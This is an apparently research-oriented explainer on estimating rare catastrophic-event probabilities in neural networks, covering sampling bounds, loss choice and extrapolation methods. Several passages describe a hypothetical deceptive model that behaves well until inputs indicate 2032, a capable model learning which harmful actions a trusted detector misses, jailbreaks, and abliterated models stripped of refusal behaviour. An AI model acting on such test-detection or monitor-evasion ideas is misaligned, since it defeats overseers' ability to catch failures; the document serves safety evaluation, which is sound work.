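# Training Estimators of Rare-Event Probabilities When Sampling Cannot Supply Labels

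## What a learned rare-event estimator is and why it needs labels

A rare-event estimator is a procedure that estimates the probability that a system will do something it almost never does. The systems here are mostly neural networks, and the events are mostly harmful, such as a language model giving working instructions for a poison or a planning system proposing something lethal. People can write the procedure by hand, or they can train a second neural network to do the estimating by showing it many systems together with the correct probability for each. Those correct probabilities are hard to get, because the usual method is to run the system many times and count how often the event happens, and for a rare enough event the count is zero.

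### The number to estimate

Much of the theory comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) introduces the problem through an imaginary AI engineering assistant. Write M for the assistant and M(x) for the action it suggests when someone gives it the project description x. Write D for a probability distribution over project descriptions. A third component, the catastrophe detector C, reads the suggested action and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. The wanted number is

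Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn at random from D.

This chance is called a *rare-event probability* when it is too small to measure by running M on random inputs. Each choice of M, D and C is a separate *instance* with its own probability. If M itself behaves randomly, we can count its random bits as part of the input, so the formula still applies.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built instances from three small language models with one, two and four layers. For D they used eight recipes for random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The "catastrophe" was that the model ranked one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They used 256 target tokens for each pairing of model and recipe, which gave 6,144 instances, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

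For events more serious than a stray token, the detector C is hard to build. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth meets this definition; a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but does not. A detector for catastrophic behaviour could itself be an AI system, weaker than M but trusted, with more time to examine each action and permission to question M about it. It can fail in two ways. It may have no chance of recognising some harmful actions, and a capable M could learn which ones. It may also raise false alarms on harmless actions, and if these outnumber the real catastrophes, they will account for most of the estimated probability. A detector that catches a given kind of catastrophe only occasionally is less of a problem, because the estimate is then too low but still above zero.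 Even an accurate estimator inherits these faults, because it estimates the probability that C fires.

In its scenario, ARC assumes that running the detector on everything M produces and blocking what it flags would take too many resources once M is in use. Blocking an action during an emergency could also be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.

### Why anyone wants it

Failures too rare to appear in testing can still occur in deployment, because deployed models handle far more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model fails on one query in a hundred million, a 1,000-query test has about one chance in 100,000 of showing a failure, but a service that handles a billion queries a day should expect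 ten failures daily. If even one failure is unacceptable, ordinary training offers little protection, because the event will probably never occur during training.

Inputs also change after release. Users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training, and may use more resources to find them than the developer did. A model may also have learned a goal that matches the intended one on the training inputs but not on others. Either way, an event that was extremely rare in testing can become common.

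The hardest case is a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like a test. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that checks every input for clues to the current year. Before 2032 it does exactly what its developers want, and starting in 2032 it does something completely different. To catch this by testing, someone has to write an input that passes the model's check for 2032 or later. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not be enough, since an intelligent system could detect that the rest of the news doesn't fit. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* warns more generally that a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", situations set up as bait.

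Estimation makes the tester's task easier because, as Hilton suggests, the tester can randomise whatever they cannot forge. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, so the tester fills in a random name, and does the same with the other doubtful details. Nearly all of the resulting documents will look fake, but a few might by luck look right, and on those the model would misbehave. The tester will probably never draw one of them, but the distribution contains them, so the catastrophe has a probability above zero, and a good enough estimator would estimate it. Anyone who has a red team (people who attack a model to find its faults) can use the same idea. The red team's method of generating inputs defines a distribution D, and one can ask how likely that method is to succeed even if it never has.

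Such an estimate can be useful even if it is imprecise. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a benign model to take by accident, whereas a deceptive model will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested. The deceptive model should therefore have a much higher probability of catastrophe, even if both probabilities are tiny. Developers could then reject the deceptive model or train it to lower the estimate.

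ARC concedes that the argument has a gap, because the estimate covers only inputs to which D gives some probability. For example, a model might behave catastrophically only when its input contains the solution to a particular cryptographic puzzle that no tester can solve. If D gives that input no probability, even a perfect estimate for D will wrongly suggest that the model is safe. Widening D to all possible inputs closes the gap in principle, but the catastrophic inputs this adds may be wildly unrealistic.

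### Hand-designed estimators

A *hand-designed estimator* is a procedure that people wrote to estimate the probability of a rare event. Importance sampling, for example, draws inputs from an altered distribution on which the event is common, and multiplies each observation by a ratio that corrects for the alteration. Activation extrapolation, which Wu and Hilton introduced, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and takes the estimate from the tail of that distribution.

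Cumulant propagation runs no inputs through the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the input distribution's cumulants (summary statistics comprising means, covariances and their higher-order analogues), then use the weights to work out how each layer changes them, through to the output. An estimate deduced from the weights in this way, without sampling, is called a *mechanistic estimate*.

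An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how such a deduction can produce a tiny probability. Suppose the detector fires only if an action is extreme in 20 specific directions at once, and for each direction an analyst finds a feature inside M that would make the action extreme in that way. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, and the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The analyst can calculate this without observing the event because they have found its *mechanism*, the internal process by which the system would produce it.

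This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that nothing connects the quantities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies reasoning that treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, and gives a small example of how it goes wrong. In a logic circuit with three inputs, treating every gate as independent yields a probability of 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 16/64, because two of the gates share an input. A person can spot the shared input in a circuit of that size, but writing a general rule that finds every such connection in a large trained network is a research programme. ARC now pursues it, aiming to at least match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation.

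### Learned estimators

A *learned estimator* is a model trained on many instances to output the probability for a new one. Each training pair consists of an input and a *label*. The input describes an instance by giving the weights of M and some description of D and C. The label is the probability for that instance, either exact or estimated. If D and C are the same in every instance, the input needs only the weights of M.

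The field of weight space learning routinely uses neural networks as inputs to other networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the field's training sets, called model zoos, some of which contain about nine thousand networks and others more than a million. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) defines a model zoo as a systematically generated population of networks with recorded weights, training settings and performance. The recorded performance can supply the labels.

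A network's weights are difficult to use as input data because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives a different list of numbers that computes the same function. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) handles this by turning each input network into a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. A "metanetwork" then merges the nodes of each layer, and the layers of each block, in a way that ignores the order of the neurons. It can process networks of up to 86 million parameters, and its tasks include predicting how well a network generalises and how robust it is. A metanetwork that predicted the probability of a catastrophe instead of robustness would be a learned rare-event estimator.

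Training also needs a measure of error, and squared error is useless here. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is only about 10⁻²⁰, even though the estimate is too high by a factor of 10⁹⁰. Wu and Hilton score hand-designed estimators with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. This loss depends only on the ratio p/q. It is zero when p and q are equal and about 206 in the example. A learned estimator needs a loss with the same sensitivity to ratios.

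### Whole instances and single inputs

A learned estimator is easy to confuse with an *input-level predictor*, a model trained to predict the probability of failure from a given input or starting state. Jones and colleagues work with one such probability, the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also concerns the chance of a harmful answer to a given query. An input-level predictor would be trained to predict a probability of this kind, though neither probability requires a trained predictor.

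The probability for an instance is the average of the input-level probabilities over D, but training an input-level predictor and averaging its outputs over random inputs can fail to estimate it. Suppose M fails with certainty on one input in a billion and never on the others. A million random inputs will almost certainly include no failing input, in which case even a perfect predictor's average over them is zero.

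Input-level predictors and learned estimators also need different training data. One run of the system on one input yields a usable training example for an input-level predictor, with a noisy label recording whether the system failed. A training example for a learned estimator is an entire system with its distribution and event, and its label summarises what would happen over all the inputs in D. Evidence that input-level predictors work is therefore only indirect evidence about learned estimators.

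### The attraction and the obstacle

One reason to learn an estimator is that no one has to invent the algorithm. If there are regularities that link a network's weights to its rare failures, training might find them whether or not any researcher can state them. The other reason is speed. *Amortization* means using compute once to train the estimator so that each later estimate takes little, which matters to a developer who wants a fresh estimate after every training step. In exchange, the developer gives up an explanation of the estimate. Christiano and colleagues grant that a system which learns from experience would come to trust good heuristic arguments after seeing them predict well, but their own aim is to formalise the reasoning. Learned estimators also face the same computational limits as any others. Accurate estimation for arbitrary functions is at least NP-hard, and so out of reach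 in practice, which means that any estimator can realistically be accurate only on some restricted family of instances.

A learned estimator needs training instances labeled with correct probabilities. For common events, running each system on random inputs and counting how often the event occurs provides these labels. But when an event's probability is far below one over the number of runs, the count is almost always zero. Instances with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ then get the same label, zero, and an estimator trained on such labels learns to output zero for the rare events it was meant to estimate.

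One substitute for labels from ordinary sampling is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a *proposal distribution*, an altered input distribution that makes *positives* (sampled inputs on which the event happens) common. The count of positives, corrected for the altered distribution, can serve as a label. Another option is to train on more common events and extrapolate, but this is risky if the rare event has its own mechanism. For example, no number of present-day inputs would trigger the branch that activates in 2032. A third option is to use networks small enough for the probability to be calculated exactly.

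The last option is to train without labels, using a *consistency constraint*, an equation or inequality that must hold among correct probabilities. For instance, if an event can happen in exactly two mutually exclusive ways, its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Halving all three estimates leaves that equation true, so the method also needs an *anchor*, a probability known in advance that fixes the scale.

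## Working out how rare an event sampling can label

A builder should work out how rare an event ordinary sampling can label before turning to substitutes. That depends on whether each label must be accurate by itself or the labels only need to be right on average.

### Labelling one instance

Sampling produces a label by running a system n times on random inputs, counting the k positives, and dividing k by n. If the true probability is p, k has a mean of np and, for small p, a standard deviation of about √(np). The label's relative error is therefore about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires np = 100, or about 100/p runs.

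If none of the n runs is positive, they give only an upper bound on p. The chance of seeing no positives is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Zero positives therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks. By this rule, a model that passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of those benchmarks, could still fail on about one such prompt in 170.

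The table shows what 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs per instance can do.

| True probability | Runs needed for 10% error | Expected positives in 65,536 runs | Chance of no positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 66 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | 0.66 | 52% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁹ | 0.0066 | 99.3% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 0.000066 | 99.993% |

In the row for 10⁻⁷, no possible outcome gives a label close to the true probability. The label is zero 99.3% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases there is one positive, which makes the label 1/65,536, about 153 times too high.

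### Pooling positives over many instances

Training can work with very noisy labels, so 65,536 runs per network can still be useful for events much rarer than 10⁻³, even though they are too few to label those events accurately.

Write Y for the label k/n and q for the estimator's output. Y is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated sampling is exactly p. (In the example, many zeros and a few labels of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ average out to 10⁻⁷.) The expected squared error is

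E[(q − Y)²] = (q − p)² + Var(Y).

The noise adds Var(Y) to the expected squared error. This term does not depend on q, so the best output is still q = p. The same is true for log loss, −Y ln q − (1 − Y) ln(1 − q), because the slope of its expected value, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. Training will rarely include the same instance twice, but it can include many similar ones, and the estimator's output for them settles near their average label.

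*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to train networks that predict quantities requiring heavy computation, such as how much each input feature contributed to a classifier's decision. The training labels are noisy estimates that take little compute. Covert, Kim and colleagues proved that training on unbiased labels recovers the correct function in the limit, while bias in the labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Noise mainly slows training, although they acknowledge that very high noise could prevent it from working. Their method was often about ten times faster than existing ones. Rare-event labels are a severe test of this result because they are so noisy. At p = 10⁻⁹, a label from 65,536 runs has a standard deviation about 124 times p.

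It is easy to bias the labels by accident. If a builder discards the instances labelled zero, perhaps because they look uninformative, every remaining label at p = 10⁻⁷ is at least 153 times too high. Replacing each zero with a small number so that its logarithm exists also biases the labels upward, as do false alarms from the catastrophe detector.

If the labels are unbiased, training is limited by the total number of positives over all instances. With m instances, n runs on each and an average probability of p̄, the expected total is m × n × p̄. A million networks with 65,536 runs each and an average probability of 10⁻⁹ yield about 66 positives. At an average of 10⁻¹², the expected total is 0.066, so there is a 94% chance that the entire training set of some 66 billion runs contains no positives. An estimator trained on a set with no positives would learn to output zero. Pooling spreads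 the runs over many networks, but 100 positives still take about 100/p̄ runs in total.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. As events become rarer and the data grow, the error in the fitted weights shrinks with the square root of the number of positives and does not depend on the total number of observations. Kaur reaches a compatible result by measuring evidence in bits. For deciding whether a harm rate is 1 in 100,000 or half that, a sample of 520 answers with one harmful answer provides about 266 times as much evidence as a sample of 520 harmless ones.

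Since negatives carry so little information, the builder can discard most of them. Wang showed that keeping every positive and only a small random fraction of the negatives loses no accuracy in the limit, provided the remaining negatives still greatly outnumber the positives. The builder then corrects the model by adding the logarithm of the kept fraction to its intercept. In the million-network example, the builder could keep one negative in a million and still have about 1,000 for each positive. This reduces training time but not sampling, because someone has to run the system to find out which runs are negative. Copying the positives to balance the data is worse, because it takes more computation and can make the fitted weights less accurate.

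An estimator can learn the average probability over the million networks to within about 12% from 66 positives. Learning which networks have higher probabilities is harder. A common rule of thumb in regression is to fit one weight for every ten events, which would mean about six here. Neural networks often fit far more parameters than such rules allow, but 66 positives are still few for ranking a million networks.

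Pooling also assumes that positives from one network tell us something about others. In Wang's theorem, a single logistic model covers all the data, and the effect of each feature stays fixed as the event becomes rarer. For a learned estimator, this means a feature of the weights that makes failure ten times as likely when failure probabilities are near 10⁻⁶ must have about the same effect when they are near 10⁻¹². If a network fails through a mechanism that no other network in the training set shares, the other networks' positives don't help estimate its failure probability.

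A small share of the networks can also produce nearly all the positives. Suppose 1,000 of the million networks have a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the rest have 10⁻¹². The average is still about 10⁻⁹ and the expected total about 66 positives, but practically all of them come from the thousand worse networks. An estimator could learn from these data that the other 999,000 are safer, but not how much safer, because zero positives in their 65 billion runs only bound their average probability below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly fifty times the true value.

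### Choosing a loss

The true probability minimizes both squared error and log loss, but both losses give common events nearly all the weight. Squared error is the more extreme of the two and barely penalizes mistakes about tiny probabilities. For small probabilities, log loss penalizes an error of a given factor in proportion to p, so a tenfold error at 10⁻³ counts a million times as much as a tenfold error at 10⁻⁹. An estimator trained on a mix of common and rare events will therefore be fitted mostly to the common ones.

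The Itakura–Saito loss removes this imbalance, and it can be derived from the requirement that noisy labels must still work. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reviews a classical result by Savage that identifies the losses whose expected value is lowest at the true mean. They are known as Bregman functions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the family as an integral. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, it is

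B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p) w(t) dt, taken from t = p to t = q,

where the positive function w(t) sets how much errors count at probability level t. Choose w(t) = t^(−α) and substitute t = pu:

B(p, q) = p^(2−α) × ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, taken from u = 1 to u = q/p.

The integral now depends only on the ratio q/p, and the factor in front carries all the dependence on rarity. Setting α = 0 gives half the squared error, with a factor of p². Setting α = 1 gives the small-probability form of log loss, with a factor of p. At α = 2 the factor disappears, and the integral works out as

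ln(q/p) + p/q − 1 = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is the Itakura–Saito loss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* also notes that, up to a constant multiplier, the power family contains every Bregman function of positive quantities that scales uniformly. It follows that no essentially different loss depends on the ratio alone and still has its minimum at the true mean.

When training uses noisy labels, Y replaces p in the loss. The term −ln Y is infinite when Y is zero, but it does not contain q, so dropping it leaves the gradients unchanged. This leaves Y/q + ln q. Its expected value is p/q + ln q, and the slope of that in q is 1/q − p/q², which is zero at q = p.

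This works only with the true value, or the noisy label that replaces it, in the numerator. The reversed loss, q/Y − ln(q/Y) − 1, divides by zero for every instance without positives. Even when all labels are nonzero, its minimum is at 1/E[1/Y], which is too low. If the label is equally likely to be 0.5p or 1.5p, the reversed loss is lowest at 0.75p. Squared error between logarithms, which Wu and Hilton report as a secondary score, is also undefined for a label of zero. Its minimum is also too low, but by less, at about 0.87p in this example.

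The order is worth checking because published descriptions differ. Wu and Hilton's paper puts the true probability in the numerator, but a footnote in ARC's blog post summarising the paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, puts the estimate there. The paper's version is the one to use, and it also penalises underestimates more heavily, which suits work on catastrophes. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. Reversing the order swaps those penalties.

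Economists call this loss QLIKE and have long used it to score forecasts of stock-market volatility. Volatility can't be observed directly, so they compare the forecasts with a noisy measurement of it. Citing work by Patton, *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index* (2025) reports that squared error and QLIKE rank forecasts consistently as long as the measurement is unbiased. In simulations with squared error, *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) found that statistical comparisons between forecasts remained valid with noisy targets, but real differences were harder to detect.

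The analogy fails for labels of zero, because *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) defines QLIKE for positive forecasts and positive observations, and most rare-event labels are zero. For a zero label the training loss is ln q, which falls without limit as q approaches zero. A long run of zeros can therefore push the output so low that the next positive produces a very large loss. To fix this, Parulekar and Liu replace the weight t^(−2) with (t + ε)^(−2) for a small ε. Integrating shows that this is equivalent to adding ε to both p and q in the Itakura–Saito loss. The new loss is finite at q = 0 and still has its minimum at q = p, though it hardly distinguishes between probabilities well below ε. To score estimates of probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, they set ε to about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

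Parulekar and Liu designed their loss to score estimators against known probabilities, and one part of it does not carry over to training. They let the user vary α to choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, and they cancel the factor p^(2−α) by dividing by it, which requires the true p. Dividing by a power of the noisy label instead would bring back the bias and, for α below 2, would mean dividing by zero whenever the label is zero.

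### Labels by brute force

In 2024, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) for each pairing of a model with an input distribution to get accurate labels for scoring their hand-designed estimators. They counted how often each token was the model's top prediction, so one set of runs gave labels for every target token. The 24 pairings took about 100 billion runs, which was practical because the models had at most four layers and the prompts at most 34 tokens. Running 2³² prompts on each of a million networks would take more than 4 × 10¹⁵ runs.

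Wu and Hilton then allowed each estimation method roughly 2¹⁶ runs per target token, 1/65,536 of the number used to produce the labels. They chose this budget so that plain sampling would almost never find a positive. This is true over most of the range, although for an event of probability 10⁻⁵ the chance of at least one positive is still 48%. The budget was also large enough for quadratic logit decomposition, a form of activation extrapolation that recombines n samples into n² artificial ones, since the square of 2¹⁶ exceeds 10⁹. To guard against overfitting, they developed the methods on four of the input distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

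The testbed has 5,926 instances instead of the 6,144 that 256 tokens in every pairing would give, because on random hexadecimal strings the two-layer and four-layer models had only 159 and 135 tokens with probabilities in the chosen range. Since the instances involve only three networks, they are enough to test an estimator but not to train one that generalises across networks.

Even with 4.3 billion runs, the rarest labels are noisy. Parulekar and Liu calculate a relative error of 4.8% at a probability of 10⁻⁷, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 48% at 10⁻⁹, where a label is based on about four positives. They count 1,310 instances with fewer than 20 positives. The rarest labels are probably also biased upward, because a token was included based on its measured probability, which required at least five positives. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ will reach five about 7% of the time.

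This noise is small compared with the errors of the estimators, which are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it can affect close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with fewer than 20 positives, their new estimator no longer beat the main competing estimator in every comparison.

The way Wu and Hilton scored the methods is a more serious problem. Several methods often returned exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton passed every estimate x through a correction, ax^c + b, before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the labels. They fitted the correction separately for each method and input distribution, and scored each token with a correction fitted to the others. A token's own label therefore does not affect its correction, but the correction still depends on up to 255 labelled tokens from the same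 distribution and the same range of probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have such labels in deployment, where those probabilities are what must be estimated.

The correction also means that the scores measure how well a method separates rarer tokens from more common ones, but not whether its estimates would be the right size without labels to correct them. A method whose estimates were all exactly 100 times too high would get a perfect score, because setting a to 0.01 corrects them. A method that always returned zero would get the same score as the best constant guess, which averages between about 2.5 and 2.6 for the three models. Wu and Hilton use that figure to represent plain sampling.

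Wu and Hilton also used labels to tune their importance samplers, which draw prompts from a proposal distribution with an adjustable "temperature". They tuned on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. A builder could do the same for a new model, since ten million runs are enough to label even the rarest of those tokens to within 10%.

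## Extrapolating from events common enough to label

Ten million runs of a system can label events with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵. For rarer events, a builder can study how the probability changes in the measurable range and extrapolate the trend. This requires a quantity along which the event goes from common to rare. Researchers have tried four: the severity of the failure, the strength of an alteration that makes the system fail more often, the weakness of the system's earlier versions, and the size of its internal activations.

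Unlike labels from plain sampling, extrapolated labels are biased, because when a trend bends, many of them are wrong in the same direction. More training data will not remove this bias, so the builder needs to know whether each kind of extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high or too low.

### Severity: continuing the highest scores in a test set

Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability p of each test query, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a thousand queries produce no failure, their elicitation probabilities measure how likely each was to cause one. The aim is to use these probabilities to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities among many more queries.

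The method first converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. Write S(x) for the fraction of queries that score above x. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under broad conditions the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which a maximum exceeds x with probability

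1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β),

and μ and β set the location and spread. Far into the tail, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm of this probability is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x. The individual scores need not follow a Gumbel distribution themselves. If the maximum of a batch of N scores does, the chance that the batch exceeds a high x is about N × S(x), so ln S(x) is the same line shifted down by ln N.

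To fit the line, the builder sorts the m test scores, treats the i-th highest as exceeded by a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries, and regresses the logarithm of that fraction on the score for the top ten. This gives a slope a, which is negative, and an intercept b. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper's formula has the sign of b reversed.) −ln p falls as a power of n. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when n grows tenfold, so the line predicts 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000.

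The label for a whole instance is the average elicitation probability over all queries. Jones and colleagues combine the measured and extrapolated scores to obtain a related quantity, the chance of at least one failure in n queries, and the same combination gives the average. In the example the average is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and about 99% of it comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. Without the line, we could therefore learn little about the label from a test set of 1,000 queries.

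For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They ran the test with two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. The simpler method of fitting a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. With 1,000 test queries, the error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

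Forecasts of the share of queries above a given elicitation probability did better. This share is itself a rare-event probability. The forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.7 for the normal fit. They covered cases where fewer than one query in m crossed the threshold.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. Measuring p by sampling many answers to each query takes much more compute. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 to 500 answers per query. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test set. They did not test forecasts beyond about three orders of magnitude, or forecasts for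 deployment queries drawn from a different distribution.

The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were more often too high than too low: only 34% were underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain this by splitting the error into parts:

- The top scores in a test set are on average rarer than their assigned positions imply. With ten scores, this tilts the line towards forecasts that are too high.
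- If scores rise more slowly in the far tail than the line does, the forecast is too high. If they rise faster, it is too low.
- If deployment contains a rare, high-scoring kind of query that the test set lacks, the forecast is too low.

Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the noise but also includes more of any curvature in the data. A more flexible tail formula can fit curvature that the line misses. Neither change helps with a kind of query that is absent from the test set.

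On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for responses beginning with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 prompts, about eight times as many. The direction of the error depends on the score, though. When they used 5,000 real prompts to forecast 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores, including response length and toxicity.

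They fix this by fine-tuning the model until its tail is straight. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Fine-tuning may suit a developer who will deploy the retrained model, but it can't be used to label an existing network, because it changes the network whose probability the builder wanted.

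### Alteration: mixing in a model that fails often

Developers often have a less safe version of their model, in which the rare failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), use such a version to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, complies with a harmful request. The less safe version is an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction responsible for refusals.

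The two models differ in their weights, but the method does not interpolate the weights. It runs both models on the same text and mixes their logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token:

logits(α) = α × original + (1 − α) × abliterated.

The program draws a token from the mixture, adds it to the text for both models, and repeats until the answer, called a rollout, is complete. Rollouts come from the abliterated copy at α = 0 and from the original at α = 1.

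The search starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards 0 in steps of 0.05, running ten rollouts at each step, until at least half the rollouts at a step comply. The program then works back towards 1 with more rollouts per step, up to 100 in the experiments, and stops when none comply. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate against α and extrapolates to α = 1.

Pernice and Aranguri present the straight line as an empirical finding, but a simplified case makes it plausible. If a single token decides whether the model complies or refuses, the log-odds of complying are the difference between two logits, which is exactly linear in α. Log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal for small probabilities. They diverge near 50%, which fits the choice to leave out higher rates.

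In this simplified case the estimate is too high. A line through the points at 50% and 1% would give about 4 × 10⁻⁶ when the true rate is 10⁻⁶. The stopping rule also tends to raise the estimate. At a true rate of 0.3%, 100 rollouts have a 26% chance of including a compliant one, and the program then records a rate of at least 1%. The estimate can also be too low. If the original model has a second route to compliance that the mixing hardly affects, the curve flattens as α approaches 1 and the line passes beneath it.

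The evaluation used harmful requests from the standard HarmBench set with which Qwen never complied in 100 rollouts. The task was to separate the requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 rollouts from those with none. Pernice and Aranguri scored this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. With 100 rollouts at every step, the method matched plain sampling's score with 20 times fewer rollouts. The ten-rollout search increased this to 28 times fewer, and varying the number of rollouts used for the fit increased it to as much as 30. The method also beat importance sampling from the abliterated copy.

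AUROC measures only the ranking, so the result does not show a 30-fold saving on labels of a given accuracy. A builder who wants labels would have to compare the estimates with measured rates.

Pernice and Aranguri state that their method needs a second model that fails more often, and that the log-linear relation may not hold in other settings. Each of their tests also covers only one request. They suggest that the same procedure would work for any pass-or-fail check, including whether a red-teaming system finds a harmful answer. To label a whole instance, the builder could draw a fresh input for each rollout. A training set of many networks would then need a second model that fails more often for each network.

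A failure-prone version of a model can also be used without extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes creating one by activation steering (altering the model's internal activations as it runs), then reweighting its answers to match the original model.

### Weaker systems: learning from earlier agents

A training run produces weaker versions of the final system. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used them to study two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Finding a fall with 95% confidence by random testing would have taken more than the roughly 300,000 episodes used to train the agent.

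Earlier versions of each agent had failed much more often, and the training run had already recorded those failures. Uesato and colleagues used the records to train an input-level predictor, f(x, θ), where x is the starting state, such as the shape of the track, and θ describes the agent by its training progress and the amount of random noise added to its actions. The label for each episode was whether the agent failed. They left out the start of training, when failures were very frequent, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and 200,000 for the humanoid.

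The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that factorises as f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how dangerous the starting state is and h measures how failure-prone the agent is. If the weaker agents fail r times as often as the final agent, they supply r times as many positives, and the predictor learns g about r times faster. It still cannot learn h accurately for the final agent, which has hardly any failures to learn from.

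For this reason, they used the predictor to choose risky starting states rather than using its predicted probability as the estimate. They then ran the final agent on those states and corrected for the choice by importance sampling. Any error in h cancels out of this calculation, so only the relative sizes of the predictor's outputs across starting states matter.

In the median case, finding a first failure took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the driving agent and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure probability is harder because it requires samples from every kind of failure. Getting within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent (about 14 times fewer) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (about 34 times fewer).

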